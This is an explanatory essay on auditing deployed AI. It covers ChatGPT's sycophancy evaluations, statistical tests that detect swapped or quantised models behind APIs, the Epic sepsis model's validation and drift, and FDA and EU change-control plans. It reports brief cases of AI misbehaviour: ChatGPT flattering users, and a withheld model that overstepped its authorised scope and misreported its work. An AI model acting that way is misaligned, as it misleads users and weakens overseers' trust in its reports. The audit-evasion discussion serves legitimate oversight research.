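OpenAI published sycophancy evaluations within months. On a scale where lower is better, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the latest GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so if the published evaluation grades responses in the same way, the good score partly reflects training for the test. The figures from real traffic are better evidence, though OpenAI produced them itself and called them preliminary. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases.

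OpenAI has also announced at least one small update. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier". The notice said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures. The developer who wrote the post could not tell whether the change also affected software built on GPT-5.

Other developments made an independent check less likely. In August 2025, OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger group that refines models after their initial training, according to a TechCrunch report that Ammon News reprinted as *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The team had always helped shape the models as well as judge them, but it now reported to the head of that group. In October, Turley told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users,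 and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

The best evidence that the new policy has had some effect is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users. OpenAI had therefore blocked a launch over behaviour, as it had promised, but in that case the evaluations gave bad results. The promise to hold back a model on testers' impressions when the metrics look good is harder to keep, and no public case shows OpenAI doing so.

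Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbot interfaces, describes "little clarity" about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of people.

### A product name that covers several models

The April update also poses a problem for outside auditors of ChatGPT, because anyone who tested "GPT-4o" in early March would have examined a different model from the one people used on April 25. OpenAI admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes. The model name has since become even less informative, because "GPT-5" in ChatGPT is a system in which a router chooses between models for each request. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that some sensitive conversations would go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI also replaced the August 15, 2025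 version of the default model on October 3. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, its work on sensitive conversations cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. Any earlier audit of those conversations was therefore out of date.

Medical device makers can agree with a regulator in advance on a plan for some changes. ChatGPT's auditors have no such plan to check an update against, so they first need to find out whether the model has changed.

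The same question arises when a company rents a model. Suppose the bank's payslip reader runs on Llama, a family of models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) Meta lets anyone download. The bank sends requests to a hosting company through an API, a connection between programs. The host can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights at lower precision), and the bank would see only slightly different answers.

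### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a statistical check that needs no access to the host's computers. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers to each, because a language model's answers vary. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

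The method scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It compares only answers to the same prompt, and then computes:

> Distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two answers from the reference match in 20 positions, two answers from the service match in 22, and an answer from the reference matches one from the service in 18. The distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. If the models were identical, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

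To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance of at least 6, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference. At that threshold, about 5 percent of tests of a service that matches the reference will give a false alarm.

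The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. Power was much lower for distinguishing 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. The test detected one round of extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It almost always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75 percent for some pairs.

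In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular host) from nine companies that offered Llama models. To avoid failing hosts unfairly, they failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, used a stricter 1 percent threshold, and repeated each test ten times. Eleven of the 31 still failed, including all four of Perplexity's. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents.

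A failed test does not prove fraud or even poor quality. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. But its answers looked less varied, which a wrong sampling setting could explain. Across endpoints, the distance correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on coding problems.

Passing the test also does not prove that a host is running the unmodified model. Together AI passed every test, although it had disclosed quantisation and was one of only two hosts to disclose any change of this kind. The disclosure may not have covered the endpoints tested, or the test may have missed the quantisation. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say that no host saw the results before publication. They also released their code and data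 so that others could check the work.

Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's weights to use as a reference, but an auditor can save a set of answers during the audit and compare later answers with them, a use that Gao and colleagues also describe. An auditor who had done this in March 2025 would probably have detected the April update. However, the distance between the two sets of answers would not have shown that the model had become sycophantic. The auditor would have needed to rerun the behavioural tests to find that out.

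### Cheaper tests, and hosts that cheat

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing tests cost too much to run regularly, so model updates go largely unmonitored. Its test requests one token of output and tracks the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens. This can detect a single step of extra training at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods, but the provider has to reveal those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for ordinary users, using the first token of each answer.

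Daily monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. At a 5 percent threshold, an honest provider would trigger about 18 false alarms a year. A 1 percent threshold would reduce that to three or four. Before accusing a provider, an auditor would therefore have to repeat the test.

A dishonest host might recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by avoiding query patterns that a host could spot. The test takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among many answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The tester must be able to download the reference model's weights.

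*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether services that resell access to other companies' models supply the model they are supposed to offer. The test asks about obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows, where each model has its own stable pattern of right and wrong answers. In trials it caught all 155 substitutions that a reseller might make to save money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17 percent would still raise none in 16 comparisons about one time in twenty. In the field, 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms were inconsistent with the model they were supposed to offer. At a 17 percent rate, the test would flag about five of 28 endpoints even if all were honest, so the reliability of the individual accusations depends heavily on how low the true rate is.

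The system prompt complicates all tests based on text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentProv* that instructions added by a provider can change the wording of answers so much that a test wrongly flags an honest provider for swapping the model. They look instead at which tools a model uses, such as a search engine or a calculator, because recent training builds these patterns into the weights. Their test caught every substitution among 630 pairs of models, with a false-positive rate of 7 percent when the system prompt changed.

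On the night of April 27, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour through the system prompt alone. Whether an alarm set off by that change is false depends on what the audit covers. A test of the model's identity should ignore the change, but an auditor who had reported on how ChatGPT treats its users would want to know about it.

A cooperative provider could offer stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but in 2022 work cited by Gao and colleagues, one proof took 41 minutes for a model far smaller than any modern chatbot. Secure hardware that certifies which software it is running may be more practical. Most simply, the provider could give the auditor a dated log of every change to the models, the router and the system prompts. The auditor could then use sampling tests to look for changes missing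 from the log.

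## A hospital sepsis alert whose performance changed

A system can get worse because of a new model, as ChatGPT did when it began flattering its users in April 2025, or because the people in its data have changed while the model stayed the same. One of the best-documented examples of the second kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives.

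Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released the model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in a patient's record a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic developed the model on data from three health care organisations and suggested thresholds between 5 and 8. A higher threshold produces fewer alerts but misses more cases, and the hospital operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, settled this trade-off by choosing 6.

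### The check at Michigan Medicine

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the sepsis alert, a test on patients from a place that had no part in building the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent.

The researchers measured the model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the model's was 0.63. Epic had stated in its information sheet that the figure would be at least 0.76, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

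At Michigan's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. It caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83 percent of the patients without sepsis (its specificity). Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, as Patient Safety Solutions notes. Staff already knew about most of the 843 cases it caught. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital got one potentially useful warning for every 38 stays with an alert. If clinicians had responded to every alert, they would have evaluated 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

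Epic disputed the results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The dispute is therefore as much about the audit criteria as about the model. An auditor who accepted Epic's definition might have confirmed Epic's figure, although Michigan's definition is closer to what a doctor needs to know.

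One academic hospital also provides limited evidence about a product used nationwide. Results elsewhere varied, and some were worse. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught 14.7 percent of cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### When fewer patients have sepsis

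Suppose two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients with the same model, at Michigan's sensitivity of 33 percent and specificity of 83 percent. Only the share of patients with sepsis differs:

| | 7% have sepsis | 3% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 300 |
| Correct alerts (33% of them) | 231 | 99 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,300 | 9,700 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 1,581 | 1,649 |
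| All alerts | 1,812 | 1,748 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 6% |

An alert is about half as useful at the second hospital as at the first, although the model is the same. Nurses at the first hospital check about 8 patients to find one with sepsis, while nurses at the second check about 18. The same thing could happen within one hospital if it extended the alert to a maternity ward, where sepsis is rarer.

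The usual monitoring figures would barely show the change. The number of alerts is only 4 percent lower, and the AUROC is the same because it compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, regardless of how many are in each group. To detect the change, a governance team would have to track the share of alerts that are correct.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change with the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. This is probably because very ill people have abnormal readings for many reasons besides sepsis. A hospital therefore can't replace the local test by adjusting Michigan's figures for its own sepsis rate.

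### The first wave of COVID-19

The mix of patients in hospitals changed within weeks in early 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts at four health systems before and after the first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients, or 9 percent. Three weeks after it, they had 1,363 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 21 percent. Part of the rise in the percentage came from hospitals cancelling elective operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But having fewer patients can't increase the total number of alerts, and that total rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Two weeks later, the total had passed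 1,500 a day.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many sepsis alerts. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues report no other pause.

The pause doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because the researchers counted alerts without checking how many were right. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. Those alerts could still have prompted the wrong response, since hospitals designed most of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. The population stability index that banks use would probably have detected the shift in scores, but it could not have shown whether the alerts were right or led to the right response. Michigan was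 right to treat the burden on nurses as a sufficient reason to act, because proving lower accuracy would have meant waiting for patient outcomes during an emergency.

### Alerts that came after the doctors had acted

Kamran and colleagues asked whether the model flagged sepsis before staff suspected it. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that staff already suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

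They then scored the same model on the same patients three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, alerts were right about as often as picking patients at random would have been. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The first row is calculated correctly, but a hospital that bought the model because of it would have been disappointed. An audit criterion for a warning system therefore needs a cut-off time as well as a threshold.

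An AUROC of 0.47 doesn't necessarily mean the model was worse than guessing. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis often reached the cut-off within hours, while patients who never had sepsis or an order suggesting that clinicians suspected it were scored until discharge, typically days later, which gave them more chances of a high score. A lactate order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion, because some are placed as part of a standard set. But the hospital's real alerts used the same highest-score logic, so it remains true that the model was of little use early in a stay, when a warning would have helped most.

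### A second version, trained at each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis that the model predicts, from one based on billing codes to a clinical one called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction.

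Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits just after it went live at four health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
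| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version's AUROC at the same sites was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version's was between 0.80 and 0.90 even before clinicians had acted, so Epic seems to have fixed the old version's worst fault. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, but a larger share of its alerts were correct than at Michigan, because its version raised false alerts for 4 percent of patients without sepsis, compared with 17 percent at Michigan. The hospitals' thresholds differ so much that it would be reckless for one to copy another's.

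The alerts are still a burden on staff, who would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The 60 percent figure also overstates the share of all sepsis cases the alert catches, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a basic blood count. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores when that count is missing. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases, so catching 60 percent of the rest means catching about 42 percent of the total.

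Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, ran the second version for more than five months in 2024, storing its scores but hiding them from clinicians, before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Between 1.2 and 2.9 percent of visits counted as sepsis, depending on the definition, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under Sepsis-3 it was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. They recalculated performance every week and found no drift, though five months is a short time to look for it.

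Responding to criticism of Epic's sepsis tool, a company spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies concern first-generation models. This is a fair defence of the current version, which 95 health care organisations were using in August 2025. More than 100 were still using the original, and the older studies are the relevant evidence for them.

### Why full access to the records is not enough

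Unlike ChatGPT's outside auditors, a hospital has every input, score and outcome. Monitoring is still hard, partly because outcomes arrive late. Half of the sepsis patients in Kamran and colleagues' data stayed in hospital for more than 11 days. Measuring deaths within 30 days means waiting a month, and by then a faulty alert may have affected hundreds of people.

A good alert also changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Staff treat them early and prevent 20 cases. The records then show sepsis in only 20 of the flagged patients, so the alert appears to have been right about 20 percent of them instead of 40 percent. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a hospital could abandon an effective model for this reason.

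One remedy is to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them. This gives a clean answer, but it is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alert. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead:

> True share of correct alerts = observed share − (alert's effect on the overall sepsis rate ÷ share of patients with an alert)

In the example, 10 percent of patients had an alert, and the alert lowered the overall rate by 20 cases in 1,000, an effect of −0.02. The corrected share is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40.

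Finding the −0.02 is the hard part. To estimate how much the treatment helps, the hospital needs data on everything that influences both a doctor's choice to treat and the patient's outcome, and no test can confirm that none of these influences is missing. The correction worked well in simulations, but it assumes one prediction per patient, so it would need more work to suit a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes.

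The bias can also run in the other direction. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if staff order both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case can be recorded as sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. In the four-system validation, Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels. This suggests that the switch to the second version did not inflate the rates, but all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version, which may have raised the historical levels.

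Finally, repeated tests of the sepsis alert's performance produce false alarms, as daily checks of a chatbot do, and separate tests for women, older patients and each ward produce more. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but detect real changes later.

### A test that runs patient by patient

Sequential monitoring addresses the last problem by setting one limit on false alarms for the whole period. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a version for hospitals based on the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a factory quality-control method. Their version uses only patients who received standard care without extra treatment, because the alert hasn't altered their outcomes.

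In its simplest form, the method assumes that the predicted risks were accurate at launch and checks for a general rise or fall in the true risk. (Epic's scores are not probabilities, so a hospital would first have to convert them.) After each patient, the software subtracts the predicted risk from the outcome, which is 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 if not. It then adds up these differences from every possible starting point to the present and keeps the largest total, ignoring the sign. It tries every starting point because nobody knows when a change might have begun.

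| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Difference | Largest total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 2.2 |

After patient 6, the largest total comes from adding the differences for patients 3 through 6: 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 2.2. The differences tend to cancel out while the model is accurate but accumulate if it starts to underestimate risk.

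The software raises an alarm if the hospital's real total exceeds that week's limit. Suppose the hospital accepts a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over 50 weeks. To set the limits, the software simulates 1,000 histories, keeping the real patients' predicted risks but drawing their outcomes at random as if the model were still accurate. Each week it sets the limit so that two of the simulated histories exceed it, then discards those two. After 50 weeks, 100 of the 1,000 histories have exceeded a limit, which is the 10 percent the hospital accepted.

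The full method also works when a model's accuracy at launch is unknown. It estimates that accuracy from an initial group of patients, keeps updating the estimate, and allows for the extra uncertainty when it sets the limit.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They began monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a false-alarm limit of 20 percent. The total started climbing in May 2020, but the alarm came only late in the year. The cause could have been new medication practices, a different mix of surgical patients or COVID-19. The method can't tell these apart, so a quality team would have had to investigate.

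They also tested a version of the model that they retrained after every ten patients. Monitoring raised no alarm for this version, though it began only in October 2020. The retrained model's AUROC was still just 0.63, but the monitoring method checked calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates), not how well the model ranked patients by risk, which is what AUROC measures.

Relying on untreated patients has drawbacks too. In simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone above a 50 percent predicted risk and the model failed mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because almost all the patients who could have revealed the fault had been treated and were therefore excluded from the data. The method also fails if doctors choose whom to treat using information missing from the records, unless the resulting bias stays constant.

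A hospital also has to decide what to monitor. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three criteria: a model's average accuracy, its accuracy in chosen subgroups, and whether it is overconfident for any group. Stricter criteria can catch problems sooner, but their alarms are harder to interpret. An alarm under the strictest criterion might mean that the model has got worse, or that it never worked well for some small group.

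### What hospitals test, and who decides

Most US hospitals use much simpler checks. A study of 2,425 hospitals by Nong and colleagues found that 65 percent used predictive models in 2023. Of the hospitals using them, only 61 percent tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported in 2025.

ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office, published newer figures in 2025. By 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI, and more of them were testing most of their models:

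| Hospitals using predictive AI that: | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Test all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Test at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Test all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitor at least some models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitor all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

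Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the "all or most" rows for 2023, so they probably measure the same thing. The improvement looks real, but hospitals reported it themselves, and only about half of those surveyed in 2024 replied. About 15 percent of respondents didn't know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, and 21 percent didn't know whether it tested for bias. The survey also doesn't show whether a hospital ran a test like Kamran and colleagues' or a quick comparison that counts every prediction until discharge.

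Richer hospitals and members of larger health systems are more likely to test their models. Small hospitals may have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely, even if they can afford the testing. At Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, only 19 visits in more than five months met the strictest of the three sepsis definitions. If a model caught 60 percent of 19 cases, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. Such hospitals need to pool their results or rely on outside validations from similar hospitals.

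Two-thirds of the hospitals in ASTP's 2024 survey made a dedicated AI committee or task force responsible for evaluating models, often alongside department heads or a committee on clinical decision support. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends that hospitals adopt the same three lines as banks.

For a sepsis alert, a committee first has to decide what the model should predict and how far ahead. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) lists this alongside calibration, thresholds, drift, external validation and alert burden. The committee then needs a plan for after launch, including who can switch the alert off at short notice, as Michigan did.

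*SMART*, a documentation template that draws on US guidance about device changes approved in advance, includes a sample plan for a clinical model. Under the plan, staff review calibration and subgroup AUROC every quarter, and they revalidate the model if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10 percent. The original Epic model would have failed the AUROC rule at Michigan. The prevalence rule matters for a hospital where sepsis falls from 7 to 3 percent of patients, but it doesn't specify whether the 10 percent is a relative change or a change in percentage points. The fall is 57 percent in relative terms but 4 percentage points, so a committee that used percentage points would not revalidate the model even though the value of each alert had halved.

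## Medical devices whose changes are approved in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is awkward for machine-learning devices, which may need retraining when their patients change, as the sepsis alert's patients did in 2020. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without asking again.

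The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency issued it on August 18, 2025, to replace a December 2024 edition with the same title, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Both editions divide a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. In the 2024 edition, the FDA warned that departing from a plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and that it could respond with seizure or an injunction.

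### What goes into a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm. The software reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original version catches 90 percent of emergencies and the plan allows this sensitivity to fall by less than 2 percentage points.

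The **description of modifications** lists each change and the reason for it. Here the only change is retraining to reduce false alarms, subject to the 2-point limit. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

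In the **modification protocol**, the manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the developers. It names the events that trigger retraining, such as a change in the data, and the parts of the model that may change. It also sets the pass marks and statistical tests before it has any results. Finally, it explains how it will tell users about the new version, revise the labelling and monitor it after release.

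The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effects of the changes on one another, and their cumulative effect. For the alarm, one risk is that a model trained to sound less often will miss more emergencies.

When an update is ready, the manufacturer has to show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that sensitivity is "non-inferior", meaning that the test rules out a loss as large as the margin. Suppose the new version catches 89.5 percent of emergencies and the plausible range runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.5. The update passes because even the largest plausible loss is smaller than the margin. With fewer test cases, the range might run from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 3, and the same update would fail. The manufacturer, rightly, bears the risk of running too small a test.

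If an update fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update. It may test again only if the cause was unrelated to the plan. If the update passes, the manufacturer keeps on file the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. The agency has approved the test, but nobody outside the company checks the result before release. An inspector can later check the record of every update against the agreed criteria.

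### Updates that fall outside

In the FDA's example, a retrained alarm can unexpectedly predict instability before it begins. That would be valuable in intensive care, but the plan includes no test of predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim that the alarm predicts instability.

The 2024 edition gives other examples of which changes need a new submission. A plan for skin-lesion software covers additional smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not a thermal camera or a version for patients instead of doctors. In another example, a manufacturer of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but judges the results against a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer also needs a new submission, even though the change was on the list.

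Changing the plan also generally requires FDA review. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower a pass mark after seeing a disappointing result. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains and updates itself, but suggests limits on how far such updates can go.

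### An update to a real device

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on version 1 when those details are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease:

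| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 points, so version 2 passed easily. The evidence that it is better is weak. It detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, instead of 34, and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217.

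A margin of 10 points is also generous for a device with a sensitivity of 41 percent, since a loss of that size would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it now catches. The test used the same patients as the study that supported the original authorisation, with records from 2005 to 2018. This makes the comparison more precise, because both versions are tested on the same cases. But developers can learn from a test set each time they use it, and old scans are poor evidence about current patients. The study lists the device's manufacturer, IMVARIA, among its affiliations.

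Most manufacturers haven't used the option. Of 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (17 percent) had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the criteria for passing and how users will hear about updates, without revealing trade secrets. But many summaries lack more basic information. Only 77 of the 168 reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether the device was tested on patients like its own, even if the summary describes the planned changes well.

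### The European exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation.

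The exemption resembles the American plan but is much vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider could write "periodic retraining to maintain performance" and argue that almost any new version was predetermined. An assessor would have good reason to reject that wording. The FDA, by contrast, has published worked examples of what qualifies.

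Researchers disagree about whether Europe already has change plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* treats them as allowed by the AI Act, whereas Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that no EU instrument yet establishes an equivalent pathway. They disagree mostly about what counts as a pathway. The Act contains an exemption, but a medical device must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on significant changes. A proposed reform would add change plans to that regulation. Until then, a manufacturer could satisfy the AI Act's exemption and still need a new assessment under device law.

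The AI Act also requires post-market monitoring. Providers of high-risk systems must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and use the data to check that the system still complies. This duty covers a gap in the rules on modification, which do not apply when a hospital's patients change but the software stays the same.

In the United States, the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor devices as they update them, but its public database of adverse events is a poor way to spot a gradual loss of accuracy, which doesn't count as an adverse event and so may never be reported. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on AI devices, which found the reporting system insufficient for assessing safety and effectiveness.

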